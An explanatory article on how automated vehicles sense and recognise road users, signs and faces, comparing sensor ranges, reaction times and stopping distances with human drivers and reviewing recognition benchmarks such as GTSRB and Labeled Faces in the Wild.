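# Sensing range and target recognition in automated vehicles, and when they prevent collisions

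## What automated vehicles are said to see better than people

An automated vehicle is one whose computer does all the driving, at least on some roads. The best-known kind is the robotaxi, which carries paying passengers, usually with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs robotaxis in a growing number of American cities. Zoox and Motional also build them, and Aurora runs driverless trucks on highways in Texas. Cars with driver assistance, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), are not automated vehicles in this sense, because a human must supervise the steering and braking throughout.

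Developers often argue that automated vehicles are safer than human drivers, largely because of what they can perceive. The sensors detect objects further away than the eye can, cover every direction, work in the dark and are not affected by fatigue, and the software reliably recognises people, signs and text. To prevent collisions, the vehicle also has to predict what other road users will do and respond correctly.

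### The claim and who makes it

Developers quote figures for how far their sensors can see. Waymo (2020) wrote that its cameras could identify pedestrians and stop signs more than 500 metres away. Waymo (2024) also gave 500 metres for the combined view of its next system, which has 13 cameras, four lidars (sensors that measure distance with laser light) and six radars (which use radio waves). In *Seeing with superhuman clarity* (2026), Aurora wrote that the lidar on its trucks reaches beyond 450 metres, and the company expects 1,000 metres from the next version. Motional's *DriverlessEd Chapter 7* (2023) gives a range of about 300 metres, and Zoox's brochure *The robotaxi designed around you* (2025) gives more than 150 metres.

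Some of these figures are sensing ranges, the greatest distances at which a sensor can detect a given object. Others are recognition distances, at which the system reliably recognises what the object is, and these are usually shorter. Aurora's lidar may reach past 450 metres, but in Aurora's demonstration video *Detecting a pedestrian at night*, the truck recognises a person on the highway shoulder at just over 300 metres. A single video chosen by the company cannot show how often the system does this.

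The claim that automated vehicles see all round is easier to accept. People see sharply only in a small central patch of the visual field and compensate by scanning, as Motional's *Super Sensors* (2022) explains, whereas the company's robotaxis carry more than 30 sensors "looking in all directions, at all times", in the words of its engineer Michael Morelli. *The automated driver as a new road user* (Storsæter, Pitera and McCormack, 2020), an independent comparison of human senses and vehicle sensors, also lists a larger field of view among the main differences. Zoox's brochure goes further and promises a view "even around corners", which is doubtful. The International Transport Forum's *Safer Roads with Automated Vehicles?* (2018) points out that buildings, terrain and thick vegetation block the line of sight of cameras, lidar and radar as well as the eye, a problem known as occlusion.

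In the dark, the vehicles' advantage comes from lidar and radar, which emit their own light or radio waves. Waymo (2021) wrote that its lidar can detect a pedestrian a city block away on a moonless night. Aurora says its lidar lets its vehicles react nine seconds sooner to hazards such as a pedestrian in the dark whom a human driver might miss. The advantage in glare is more contested. Waymo (2026) claims that its newest cameras can capture detail in deep shadow while headlights shine straight into them, but Morelli conceded in 2022 that human eyes adjust faster than cameras when a car drives from bright sun into a tunnel.

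Automated vehicles are often said to be more attentive than people, an advantage that has little to do with sensor quality. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision*, a 2023 thesis on machine learning for driving, states that automated vehicles are not prone to distraction, inebriation or fatigue. Tesla's *The Future of Transport* similarly states that "Cameras don't blink, feel tired or get distracted", but the product it describes is driver assistance, so a person, who can get tired or distracted, must still supervise it. Aurora claims that a person can follow only a few road users at once, while its software estimates the position and speed of every one it tracks and updates those estimates thousands of times a second.

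Developers claim that their vehicles beat people on range and in darkness, but only that they match people on recognition. Waymo says that its vision system interprets "the same semantic details we do", such as road signs and the colours of traffic lights. Waymo's *Utilizing key point and pose estimation for the task of autonomous driving* (2022) describes software that locates a pedestrian's joints in three dimensions and uses them to determine posture, gestures and the direction of the head. The software can work from a single leg or arm showing between two parked vehicles, but it does not identify the person.

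### How cameras, lidar and radar work

A camera focuses light onto a chip whose pixels record brightness and colour, typically 20 to 60 times a second, according to the review *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles*. This makes it the sensor for reading visual information such as lane markings, the words on signs and the colour of traffic lights. It measures distance poorly. A small object nearby and a large one far off can fill the same pixels, so with a single camera the software has to infer depth from cues such as apparent size and perspective. Iqbal, Massoud and Noureldin (2026), in *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*, call these errors silent because the software may report a wrong distance with high confidence. Cameras also depend on outside light, and darkness, low sun, fog and rain all degrade the image. Many LED traffic lights flicker too fast for people to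 notice, and a short exposure can fall in the off-phase and record a lit signal as dark, unless the camera's designers have corrected for it.

Lidar sends out pulses of infrared laser light and times their return. The distance is R = cτ/2, where c is the speed of light and τ is the round-trip time, so an echo from 300 metres away returns after two millionths of a second. Measurements in many directions form a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture made of dots, by day or night. Lidar does not capture the colour of a traffic light, and rain and fog scatter or absorb its beam. The dots also get farther apart with distance. At an angular resolution of 0.1 degrees, which the International Transport Forum gave as typical in 2018, neighbouring dots are about 9 centimetres apart at 50 metres and about 52 centimetres apart at 300. A pedestrian at 300 metres may be only one or two dots wide, which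 is enough to detect an object but perhaps not to identify it. Newer lidars have finer resolution, but their dots still spread out with distance.

Radar works like lidar but uses radio waves instead of light, and it also measures speed directly. Waves that bounce off an approaching object return at a slightly higher frequency, and the size of the shift gives the object's speed towards the sensor. Some lidars, including Aurora's, use the same effect. Darkness does not affect radar, and fog, rain and dust affect it much less than they affect light. Radar is weak on detail, however. The International Transport Forum put its resolution at between 0.5 and 5 degrees, which means a blur 0.9 to 9 metres wide at 100 metres, and rated it poor at telling one kind of object from another. Echoes that reach the sensor after bouncing off a wall or another car add further errors. The latest "imaging" radars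 are sharper, and Waymo says that its own can track the size of objects as well as their distance and speed.

Most developers therefore combine the sensors, which is called sensor fusion. In an example from Waymo, a camera detects a stop sign, but lidar shows that it is a reflection in a shop window or a picture on the back of a bus. Tesla relies on cameras alone and expects better software to compensate for the lack of other sensors. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads onboard software at Waymo, rejects this approach in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026): "if you just can't see it, the AI can't do much." As Axios notes, Waymo has a commercial interest in this debate.

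Bad weather remains a problem even for vehicles with a full set of sensors. The UK's National Physical Laboratory and Met Office ran radars, lidars and cameras outdoors for two years, aimed at fixed targets up to 250 metres away. In *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026) found that performance often fell as rain or fog thickened. But wet sensor windows and wet targets also affected the results, so they could not easily determine how severe the weather must be before a sensor becomes unreliable. They also explain that a vehicle needs to keep track of its own limits, because if heavy rain cuts a camera's range from 100 metres to 20, software that does not register the change will treat everything beyond 20 metres as empty road.

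### From sensor to brake

Suppose a woman walks up to the kerb on a dim street, 60 metres ahead of a robotaxi travelling at 50 km/h. The car will reach her in a little over four seconds. Five things have to happen before it can respond properly.

**Detection** means registering that something is there. For example, the lidar returns a narrow upright cluster of dots beside the road, the radar picks up a weak echo that shows slight movement, and the camera records a dark patch against a slightly less dark wall.

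**Recognition** assigns the object to a kind. The software compares the cluster and the patch with patterns it learned in training and labels them "pedestrian". The label determines what the car does with the object next. According to Motional, the system can ignore a wall or a tree but has to keep track of a car, a motorcycle or a small animal. Some objects will fit no label, so Aurora runs a second program on whatever the main one leaves unexplained. It scores each remaining object by how important it is to avoid, using its size, likely material and motion. Near El Paso, this program flagged a charred trailer that was blocking part of the lane, an object unlike anything in its training, and the truck drove around it. A vehicle can therefore sometimes respond well to an object it does not recognize, but this is harder with a person, who may move, than with a stationary trailer.

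**Prediction** estimates where a pedestrian will go next. They might wait, cross, or step out and then change their mind, and the software assigns a likelihood to each path. Recognising the position of the head and body helps because, according to Waymo, the head often indicates where a person plans to go and the body shows which way they are already heading. Motional's system updates its predictions ten times a second, or once every 1.4 metres at 50 km/h.

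**Planning** sets the car's speed and path. The car could hold its speed, slow down, move over within the lane or stop. Traffic law and comfort limit these options, since a car that brakes hard for everyone standing at a kerb would be useless as a taxi. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate program that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic rules and can block a dangerous one.

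**Control** turns the chosen path into commands to the steering, motor and brakes. After that it is up to the tyres.

An early mistake can affect every later step in this chain. Iqbal and colleagues describe a case where the camera has slipped out of alignment with the lidar by one degree, which puts the two sensors' views 1.75 metres apart at a distance of 100 metres. The software then matches the camera's image of a pedestrian with the wrong lidar points and records her position as more certain than it is. As a result, the prediction is too narrow and the planner accepts an unsafe gap. Every later step has worked as designed, and the danger becomes visible only when the car moves.

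Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" systems, Axios reports, in which one neural network, rather than five separate programs, takes in raw sensor data and puts out steering commands. Waymo merges the steps only partly. The model in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) is trained as a whole but still produces a list of objects, predicted movements and candidate paths that other software can check. A pure end-to-end system must still accomplish every step in some form, but it is harder to tell afterwards which one went wrong.

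### Stopping distance

How much time the steps may take depends on how far the car travels before it comes to rest. On a level road, with the brakes fully applied, the stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2μg)

Here d is the stopping distance in metres and v is the speed in metres per second when the hazard comes into view. The reaction time t, in seconds, runs from that moment until the brakes take hold. The friction coefficient μ measures how well the tyres grip the road (about 0.8 on dry asphalt, less in the wet), and g is gravitational acceleration, 9.81 m/s². The vehicle travels a distance of v·t during the reaction time and v²/(2μg) while braking.

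A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres per second and takes 12.3 metres to brake on a dry road, whoever is driving. If, for illustration, a human driver takes 1.6 seconds to react and a computer takes 0.5, the car travels 22.2 metres before the human brakes and 6.9 metres before the computer does. The total stopping distances are then 34.5 and 19.2 metres, and the difference of about 15 metres comes entirely from reacting sooner.

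Sensing range does not appear in the formula and affects only how early a driver or computer can start to react. On a clear, well-lit street a human driver already sees much further than 35 metres, so a lidar that reaches 300 metres adds little to the ability to stop. Range matters more on a highway, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed, and at night, when headlights may show a driver less road than the car needs to stop. But if the woman steps out from behind a van 15 metres ahead, neither the human nor the computer can stop in time from 50 km/h. A lower speed before she appeared would have helped. Waymo says that its system slows for blind spots and "does not outdrive what it can see". That is a rule about planning, and a careful human driver can follow it too.

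The International Transport Forum sorted the possible crashes of automated vehicles by cause: a botched handover between computer and human, a sensor that misses or misidentifies something, or a situation that the software's designers did not foresee. Better sensors directly help only with the second. An analysis of any collision, or any avoided collision, should therefore identify the step at which the vehicle put somebody at risk or prevented the crash.

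## How far people and sensors can see

*Sensor Fusion* (Schoettle, 2017), an early attempt from the University of Michigan to put human sight and vehicle sensors on one scale, compared an alert human driver with a hypothetical automated vehicle. The sensors are nearly a decade old and their ranges have grown since, but the comparison shows the benefits and limits of a longer range.

Schoettle put radar's range at about 250 metres, lidar's at about 200 and a single camera's at about 150. The human eye has no fixed range. How far it can see an object depends on the object's contrast and the size of its image on the retina, so it can pick out the Andromeda galaxy, some 2.5 million light years away. For a pedestrian or an object in the road, Schoettle put the realistic limit at 1,000 metres or more by day and about 75 metres at night under typical American low-beam headlights.

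In 2017, human drivers could see farther by day than any sensor. Lidar and radar could detect things farther away than drivers could only at night, when the sensors kept their full range and drivers lost more than nine-tenths of theirs. Even then, the advantage applied mainly to things without lights, such as pedestrians, animals and fallen cargo. Schoettle assumed that a driver could see another car's headlamps from well beyond 75 metres.

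The daytime figure of 1,000 metres is open to question. Michael Morelli of Motional said that at 200 to 300 metres people can make out some things, "but they have to be pretty bright". Resolution may explain part of the disagreement. Schoettle put the eye's resolution at about 0.02 degrees, or 35 centimetres at 1,000 metres. At that distance a standing adult is about five resolvable units tall and one or two wide, which is enough to show that something is there but probably not enough to tell a person from a post. At 250 metres the same adult is about twenty units tall.

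Schoettle also rated people and sensors on a list of driving tasks:

| | Human | Radar | Lidar | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects | Good | Good | Good | Fair |
| Classifying objects | Good | Poor | Fair | Good |
| Estimating distance | Fair | Good | Good | Fair |
| Detecting edges | Good | Poor | Good | Good |
| Tracking lanes | Good | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Visibility range | Good | Good | Fair | Fair |
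| Working in poor weather | Fair | Good | Fair | Poor |
| Working in the dark | Poor | Good | Good | Fair |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and Schoettle adapted them partly from an investment bank's review of the sensor industry. They still show a problem with quoting only the longest sensor range on a vehicle, because radar reached furthest but Schoettle rated it poor at classifying what it found. Seeing in the dark was the only perceptual task on which he rated people poor.

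### Separating range from reaction time

Schoettle then used the stopping-distance formula to calculate the highest speed at which each driver could still stop within the distance it can see. On a dry road, he gave the human driver a reaction time of 1.6 seconds and the computer 0.5. For bad conditions, he assumed a wet road with half the grip and reaction times of 2.5 and 0.75 seconds. The human times come from published work on how drivers respond to unexpected hazards. Schoettle found little published data on computers, so he estimated their times after talking to people who knew the technology.

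At night on a dry road, the human driver could stop within 75 metres at speeds up to 85 km/h, and the automated vehicle could stop within its radar's 250-metre range at speeds up to 210 km/h. On a wet road, the limits were 60 km/h for the human driver and 145 km/h for the automated vehicle. By day, with 1,000 metres of clear road in view, the human driver's limit rose to 405 km/h. Few cars can go that fast, so on an open road in daylight, how far a driver can see does not limit their ability to stop.

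The gap between 85 and 210 km/h comes from both a longer range and a faster reaction. Schoettle did not separate the two effects. The table below does so with his formula, keeping his assumption of a dry road and changing one input at a time. The two mixed cases, 110 and 185 km/h, are new calculations that do not appear in *Sensor Fusion*.

| Reaction time | Hazard comes into view at 75 m | Hazard comes into view at 250 m |
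|---|---|---|
| 1.6 seconds (human) | 85 km/h | 185 km/h |
| 0.5 seconds (computer) | 110 km/h | 210 km/h |

At night, a computer's faster reactions raise the safe speed by about 25 km/h, and radar's longer range raises it by about 100 km/h. Schoettle's estimate of the computer's reaction time is rough, but the result depends little on it. If the computer needed a full second to react, its safe speed would fall only from 210 to about 200 km/h. It would fall further, to about 160 km/h, if the car could not brake until its camera had classified the object, at 150 metres. That is still nearly twice the safe speed for a human driver, so the sensors have a large advantage on a dark, fast road even under cautious assumptions.

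In town, however, at 50 km/h, a human driver needs about 59 metres to stop on a wet road and a computer about 35, both within the 75 metres that low beams light up. A sensor that reaches 250 metres would not shorten either distance. Schoettle noted that below 50 km/h, an automated vehicle with the slower of its two reaction times stops in less distance on a wet road than a quick human driver does on a dry one.

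Early detection also lets a car brake more gently. From 110 km/h, a car with the computer's reaction time needs about 75 metres to stop with full braking. If it brakes at 2 m/s², about a quarter of full braking, it needs about 250 metres. The gentler stop is easier on passengers and gives the traffic behind more time to respond. Morelli likewise said that detecting and classifying objects from further away makes the ride more comfortable.

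A vehicle that detects a hazard early can also move out of the way. In Aurora's night-time video, the truck changes lanes early to leave room for the person on the shoulder. At 65 mph (105 km/h), a driver who first saw the person at 75 metres would have about two and a half seconds to check the next lane and move over. Waymo gives bad weather as another reason for long range. It builds spare capability into its sensors so that enough remains when weather reduces it.

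### Traffic from the side

Makers usually quote range for the view ahead, but many collisions involve a vehicle approaching from the side. In one of Schoettle's examples, an automated vehicle and another car approach a junction at right angles, both at 65 km/h, with nothing blocking the view. The layout resembles a crash involving a Google test car in Mountain View, California, in September 2016, although Schoettle did not try to reconstruct it.

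A human driver could see the other car for at least seven seconds before the collision, even at night, because its headlamps would be on. The lidar would detect it just under six seconds before. The camera might detect it at about five seconds, or miss it altogether as the car moved along the edge of its view. At this speed, the human driver's stopping distance equals just under three seconds of travel, and the computer's just over one and a half. That leaves both with about four seconds to spare, though the human driver may have slightly more, because the computer's faster reaction only makes up for its later detection.

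In a second example, an oncoming vehicle turns across the path of a car travelling at 88 km/h. Schoettle based the layout on the May 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, of a Tesla using driver assistance. This time the computer had about one second more than the human driver. Such comparisons depend heavily on the angle of approach and where the sensors point.

Longer-range sensors have weakened the first example. With the same geometry, a lidar that reached 300 metres to the side would detect the crossing car almost 12 seconds before the collision. But four seconds to spare was already enough for either driver to stop, if the driver understood what was happening. Schoettle assumed that both would make the right decision, and warned that the time available to react is separate from the likelihood that an automated vehicle will react.

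Schoettle's evidence for that warning was a 2011 report on automatic emergency braking by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. In these two kinds of crash, the systems usually recognised the other vehicle very late or not at all before impact. They relied mainly on radar and single cameras, and Schoettle expected lidar and paired cameras to perform better. He added that a system that waits for two sensors to agree before braking, usually to avoid false alarms, can lose time in these situations.

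### Sensor ranges in 2026

Developers now quote ranges well beyond those of 2017, but few say what object they apply to. The object matters greatly for lidar, which detects reflected light. For a surface wider than the beam, the amount of returning light falls roughly with the square of the distance, so a surface that reflects a quarter as much light is detectable at only about half the distance.

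The lidar maker Aeva specifies range more precisely than most. It quotes 250 metres for its Atlas lidar against a target that reflects 10 per cent of the light, roughly comparable to dark clothing, and a maximum of 500 metres. Daimler Truck and Torc Robotics intend to use Atlas on their automated trucks, and S&P Global's *Aeva delivers Atlas 4D lidar C-samples to Daimler Truck and Torc Robotics* reports that the first samples have arrived. For Atlas Orion, a related roadside model that monitors traffic, Aeva quotes up to 500 metres for vehicles but up to 200 for vulnerable road users, who include pedestrians and cyclists. Applying the vehicle figure to a person would therefore overestimate the range by a factor of two and a half.

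According to Aurora (2025), its system identifies pedestrians, vehicles and debris in the dark up to 11 seconds sooner than a human driver. A truck at 65 mph covers about 320 metres in that time. If a human driver sees an unlit pedestrian at 75 metres, the system would have to identify the person at almost 400 metres to have an 11-second lead. In Aurora's video it did so at just over 300 metres, which gives a lead of nearly eight seconds. That is still a long time on a highway, but the 11-second claim seems to describe favourable cases.

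Aurora began running driverless trucks with its second generation of hardware in July 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). InsideEVs reports that the new forward lidar detects objects half a mile away, or about 800 metres, in direct sunlight or at night. Aurora itself gave a higher figure in May, when Mufaddal Ezzy, who heads its government relations, told the California Transportation Commission that the next lidar reaches 1,000 metres. His slides, *Autonomous Trucking* (Ezzy, 2026), describe this as "more than 34 seconds of planning horizon", which is the time a truck takes to travel 1,000 metres at 65 mph. They do not give the size or reflectivity of the object at that distance.

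Waymo has become less specific about sensing range over time. The camera range it gave in 2020 was for pedestrians and stop signs. Waymo (2021) gave a lidar range of 300 metres for "objects", and the 500-metre range given in 2024 did not specify a target. When Waymo announced in February 2026 that its sixth-generation system would begin driving without a human at the wheel, it wrote that the new lidar "sees at greater distances" but gave no figure.

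The same announcement describes a 17-megapixel camera chip, while 5 or 8 megapixels is common in cars. More pixels do not necessarily increase range, because a wide lens spreads them over a larger scene. Waymo has used at least some of the extra resolution to reduce the number of cameras. Its older Jaguars have 29, according to Waymo, and the new system has 13.

*TruckDrive* (Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues, 2026) describes a research truck that Torc and Princeton University equipped with 8-megapixel cameras, which spread 3,848 pixels across about 53 degrees. Each pixel therefore covers about 0.014 degrees, slightly finer than the resolution Schoettle gave for the eye. At 500 metres, a pedestrian would be about four pixels wide and 14 tall. The truck also carries cameras with longer lenses, which put more pixels on a distant object but cover less of the road. By day, then, good cameras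 now roughly match the eye on detail, whereas in 2017 Schoettle considered 150 metres a realistic operating range for a single camera.

### Why heavy trucks need the most range

Heavy trucks need long sensing range more than any other vehicle because they take longer to stop and spend most of their time at high speed. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Air Brake Systems* requires most loaded truck tractors to stop within 250 feet (76 metres) from 60 mph. The formula gives a braking distance of about 46 metres for a car on a dry road at the same speed.

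Aurora explains its need for range with the example of an 80,000-pound truck travelling at 65 mph. If the truck only just meets the federal limit on braking distance, it needs about 89 metres to brake from that speed. This is more than the 75 metres that Schoettle assumed drivers can see with low beams, so even a driver who reacted instantly would hit an unlit object that came into view at that distance, unless there was room to steer round it. Including reaction time, the truck needs about 136 metres to stop with a normal human driver and about 104 with a computer. To be sure of stopping within 75 metres, the human driver would have to slow to about 72 km/h (45 mph). Few truckers drive that slowly on an empty interstate, and on such a road at night a long-range sensor can prevent a collision that a sober, attentive driver at normal speed could not.

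Estimates of how much sensing range is enough vary with what the truck is supposed to do. Ghilotti and colleagues estimate that a fully loaded truck at 120 km/h needs more than 150 to 200 metres to stop. At that speed, a system with a range of 80 metres would have 2.4 seconds' warning, and sensing and planning could use up all of it before the brakes engaged. In *Self-Supervised Sparse Sensor Fusion for Long Range Perception* (2025), Palladin, Brucker and colleagues set the minimum at 250 metres for any vehicle above 100 km/h, which leaves room for planning as well as braking. They add that forty-ton trucks need to plan further ahead than cars. *AevaScenes* (2026), a driving dataset for long-range perception, puts the requirement at 400 metres for 60 mph, which is about 15 seconds of travel.

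Fifteen seconds is more than nine times the reaction time that Schoettle assumed for a human driver, so the largest of these figures makes sense only as an allowance for gentle manoeuvres. A truck that slows from 65 mph at 1 m/s², gently enough that the cargo stays put and the cars behind can easily follow, takes about 440 metres to stop, close to the 450 metres that Aurora quotes for its first lidar. For an emergency stop on a dry road, 200 metres would be enough. The higher figures should also be treated with some caution because much of the research on this question comes from companies that make long-range lidar or plan to use it.

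All these distances assume that the truck has recognised the hazard, or at least identified it as something it must not hit. Recognition gets much harder with distance. *AevaScenes* reports that beyond about 150 metres, objects have fewer than ten lidar points each, which makes them difficult even for human annotators to label.

Ghilotti and colleagues measured how distance affects software's ability to detect objects. They collected driving data in eight American states, labelled objects up to 1,000 metres away in the camera images and up to 400 metres away in three dimensions, and trained several published models on the data. They scored the models by average precision, which rises as a model finds more of the objects, raises fewer false alarms and draws boxes around the objects more accurately. The best model for finding objects in camera images scored 64 per cent within 50 metres, 43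 per cent between 150 and 250 metres, and 15 per cent beyond 250 metres.

Locating objects in three dimensions, which a truck must do to determine whether something is in its lane, was harder still. The score of a model that used only cameras fell from 36 per cent within 50 metres to 0.3 per cent between 150 and 250 metres. The score of a model that combined lidar with cameras fell only from 32 to 23 per cent. Between 150 and 250 metres, software that estimated distance from a pair of cameras was wrong by an average of 20 metres or more, about the length of an articulated truck.

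These results come from models that research groups designed for city driving, not from the software on commercial trucks. The camera-based models also had to shrink images to a third of their original resolution because computing power was limited. Aurora's video suggests that a company's own system did better at least once. But Ghilotti and colleagues used lidars with a range of 400 metres, and the models they tested had already lost much of their accuracy by 250 metres.

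## Recognising faces, signs and text

Developers of automated vehicles mostly claim that their systems match people at recognition. The stronger claim, that computers recognise things better than people do, comes from a few image tests of the early 2010s. Computers won some of those tests, at first narrowly, but the organisers had selected and cropped the images, which removed much of what makes recognition hard from a moving car.

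### The German traffic sign contest of 2011

*Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) reported the final of the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), in which software and people sorted the same photographs of road signs into 43 types. The organisers took the photographs from about ten hours of daytime video filmed on German roads, and cropped each one to the sign and a narrow margin around it. The test set had 12,630 images, the smallest 15 pixels across.

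Thirty-two people each sorted about 400 images and scored 98.84 per cent on average. Some may have been given harder images than others, so the organisers also tested eight people on a fixed sample. They then had the best of the eight sort the whole test set over several sessions, and that person scored 99.22 per cent. The winning software, a committee of neural networks from the Swiss institute IDSIA, scored 99.46 per cent.

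The winners wrote in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012) that humans "produced twice as many errors". This is true of the average person, whose score corresponds to about 147 errors, compared with the networks' 68. The best person made about 99. The second-placed team's software scored 98.31 per cent, lower than the average person.

The scores for each kind of sign, in per cent, show where the networks gained their lead:

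| Kind of sign | Winning networks | Best person |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limits | 99.47 | 98.32 |
| Other prohibitions | 99.93 | 99.87 |
| End of a restriction | 99.72 | 98.89 |
| Mandatory directions | 99.89 | 100.00 |
| Danger warnings | 99.07 | 99.21 |
| Signs with a unique design | 99.22 | 100.00 |

Speed-limit signs made up a third of the images and more than 70 per cent of the best person's errors, mostly because the digits were hard to tell apart at low resolution. That person made no mistakes on signs with a unique design, such as the stop sign and the yellow diamond that marks a priority road. A single priority-road sign caused more than 15 per cent of the networks' errors because overexposure had washed out its yellow centre, though people easily recognise the sign by its shape. The networks also failed on a few signs with reflections or graffiti, which Stallkamp and colleagues considered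 easy for people.

The best person made no errors on sign images larger than 45 pixels. The largest images showed signs close to the car, and the software did worse on these, possibly because of motion blur.

The contest did not test whether systems could find a sign before classifying it. Stallkamp and colleagues cite an earlier system that had to do both and handled 85.3 per cent of signs correctly overall, although its classification step alone had an error rate below 9 per cent. The contest also had no night-time images and no unfamiliar signs. The organisers had filmed 70 types of sign but dropped those with too few examples. They also discarded any individual sign that appeared in fewer than 30 frames, which would include signs the car passed quickly. The test put people at a disadvantage too, since a driver normally sees a sign several times while approaching it and can use the surrounding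 road as context.

GTSRB's *Results* page lists a later network with 99.71 per cent accuracy, or about 37 errors. Software is therefore clearly better than the average person at recognising familiar German signs in cropped daytime images.

### How well newer models read signs

Many recent tests use vision-language models, neural networks that learn from images and text together and can answer questions about a picture. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes several ways of adapting them to signs. One kind of model scores how well an image matches the written name of each sign and picks the best match. Another generates the name. The 2011 networks could only choose among 43 fixed answers, whereas a model that matches images to names can in principle recognise a new sign once somebody adds its name to the list.

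Despite this flexibility, the models do not read every sign reliably. *DriveQA* (2025), a test modelled on the driving theory exam, found that even after extra training, models did not consistently exceed 90 per cent accuracy on guide signs and temporary traffic control signs, the types they read best. Nine of the ten worst-performing sign types were regulatory or warning signs. These errors matter more than errors on guide signs, because a car that misreads a regulatory sign may fail to give way rather than just take the wrong exit.

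*Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025) tested models small enough that they could plausibly be used in a car. In simulated scenes, many of them read traffic signs about as well as people, and the Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, were almost as accurate at 30 metres as close up. But most models got steadily worse at telling colours apart as the distance grew, while people stayed accurate. The human results came from a small evaluation and are only indicative. Thirty metres is also a short distance for this purpose, because a car at 50 km/h covers it in just over two seconds.

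Recognising a sign is easier than understanding a scene. In *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026), people and models answered questions about sequences of driving images. The best model got 57 per cent right and people got 62.5 per cent. Both did fairly well at judging whether things were moving and at detecting traffic lights, but poorly at most other tasks. The low human score suggests the questions were hard or ambiguous, so the small gap is weak evidence that the models understand traffic nearly as well as drivers do.

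These are all general-purpose or research models. Robotaxi developers rarely publish comparable scores for their own software, which also uses lidar, detailed maps and far more driving data.

### Matching faces

Face recognition covers two tasks. In verification, the software decides whether two photographs show the same person. In identification, it matches a person to one in a gallery, and sometimes must also detect when the person is not in it. The best-known claim that computers recognise faces better than people concerns verification on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of more than 13,000 photographs of 5,749 people, released in 2007.

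*Labeled Faces in the Wild*, a survey by Learned-Miller, Huang and colleagues, some of whom made the dataset of the same name, cites tests of how well people can tell whether two photographs show the same person. People were right for 99.2 per cent of pairs when they saw the whole photographs, 97.53 per cent when they saw only a close crop of the face, and 94.27 per cent when they saw only the hair, body and background. Many of the photographs show celebrities, which helped people because they had seen some of the faces before.

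*Surpassing Human-Level Face Verification Performance on LFW with GaussianFace* (Lu and Tang, 2014) reported the first machine score above human level, 98.52 per cent. The human score used for comparison was 97.53 per cent for cropped faces, and people who saw the whole photograph still did better than the machine. Machines soon passed that higher human score too. ArcFace, a method that Deng, Guo and colleagues published in 2019, reached 99.83 per cent.

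People outperformed software for longer under harder conditions. *A Study on the Impact of Face Image Quality on Face Recognition* (2023) cites earlier comparisons in which people did better on extremely difficult images and on faces in video, especially when the scene offered other clues. According to its home page, Labeled Faces in the Wild contains very few children and no babies, and only a small part of the set involves poor lighting, extreme poses, strong occlusion or low resolution. An older program also detected all the faces in the set, so the test excludes any face that program missed.

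A driver would encounter all these conditions at once. With the 8-megapixel cameras on Torc's research truck, a face 15 centimetres wide spans about 12 pixels at 50 metres. A high score on sharp portraits does not show how well software would recognise a face at that resolution.

### What a face can tell a driver

An automated vehicle would benefit from detecting whether a pedestrian has noticed it, but it does not need to identify the pedestrian. Gaze is the most direct clue. Head direction is rougher but much easier to make out, since a head is more than ten times as wide as an iris.

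In *Eye contact between pedestrians and drivers*, AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019) tested whether pedestrians can see drivers well enough to settle who goes first by eye contact, as many people believe they do. In typical lighting, more than 90 per cent of people could not tell where a driver was looking from 15 metres away, and could not see the driver at all from 30 metres. The researchers estimated that, on a street with a 25 mph (40 km/h) limit, more than 99 per cent of pedestrians would start to cross before they could see the driver or the driver's gaze. They concluded that pedestrians mostly rely on how the vehicle is moving.

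Observations of real traffic support the same conclusion. Lee, Madigan and colleagues watched pedestrians and drivers in three European cities and found what their paper's title states, *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (2021). Eye contact can still influence drivers at close range. In *A pedestrian's stare and drivers' stopping behavior* (2015), Guéguen, Meineri and Eyssartier had people wait at a crossing and either stare at the approaching driver or look elsewhere. About two-thirds of drivers stopped for those who stared, and just over half for those who did not.

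A camera on a car has a slightly easier task than the pedestrians in AlAdawy's experiment, because it does not have to look through a reflecting windscreen from outside. But an iris 12 millimetres wide covers only about three pixels on the Torc truck's cameras at 15 metres, and fewer than two at 30. An automated car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 19 metres to stop on a dry road, so by the time its software could read a pedestrian's gaze, the car might be too close to stop.

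Head direction is more useful. In *Context-Based Pedestrian Path Prediction*, Kooij, Schneider and colleagues (2014) studied people who walked up to a kerb and either stopped or carried on. Their model used head direction to estimate whether the person had seen the car, and combined this with the person's distance to the kerb and how close car and person would come if neither changed course. It predicted the person's path one second ahead more accurately than a model based on movement alone. The gain came from all three clues together, so it does not measure the value of head direction by itself.

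Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos found in *Are They Going to Cross?* (2017) that adding information about the surroundings to the image of the pedestrian improved predictions of crossing by at least 20 per cent. The presence of a zebra crossing or traffic light can therefore matter as much as the pedestrian's head movements.

Waymo's pose software estimates the direction of a person's head from points on the body, and is the clearest documented case of a robotaxi developer using such clues. No robotaxi developer appears to have documented software that follows pedestrians' gaze or identifies them by their faces. When production cars analyse a face, it is usually the driver's, because some driver-assistance systems use a cabin camera to check that the driver is watching the road.

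### Whom pedestrian detectors miss

Some pedestrian detectors are more accurate for people with lighter skin than for people with darker skin. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) had people label pedestrians in driving images by skin tone, then compared how well standard models detected each group. The average gap in accuracy was about five percentage points. It remained after the researchers partly controlled for occlusion, and it narrowed when they changed how the models weighted errors during training.

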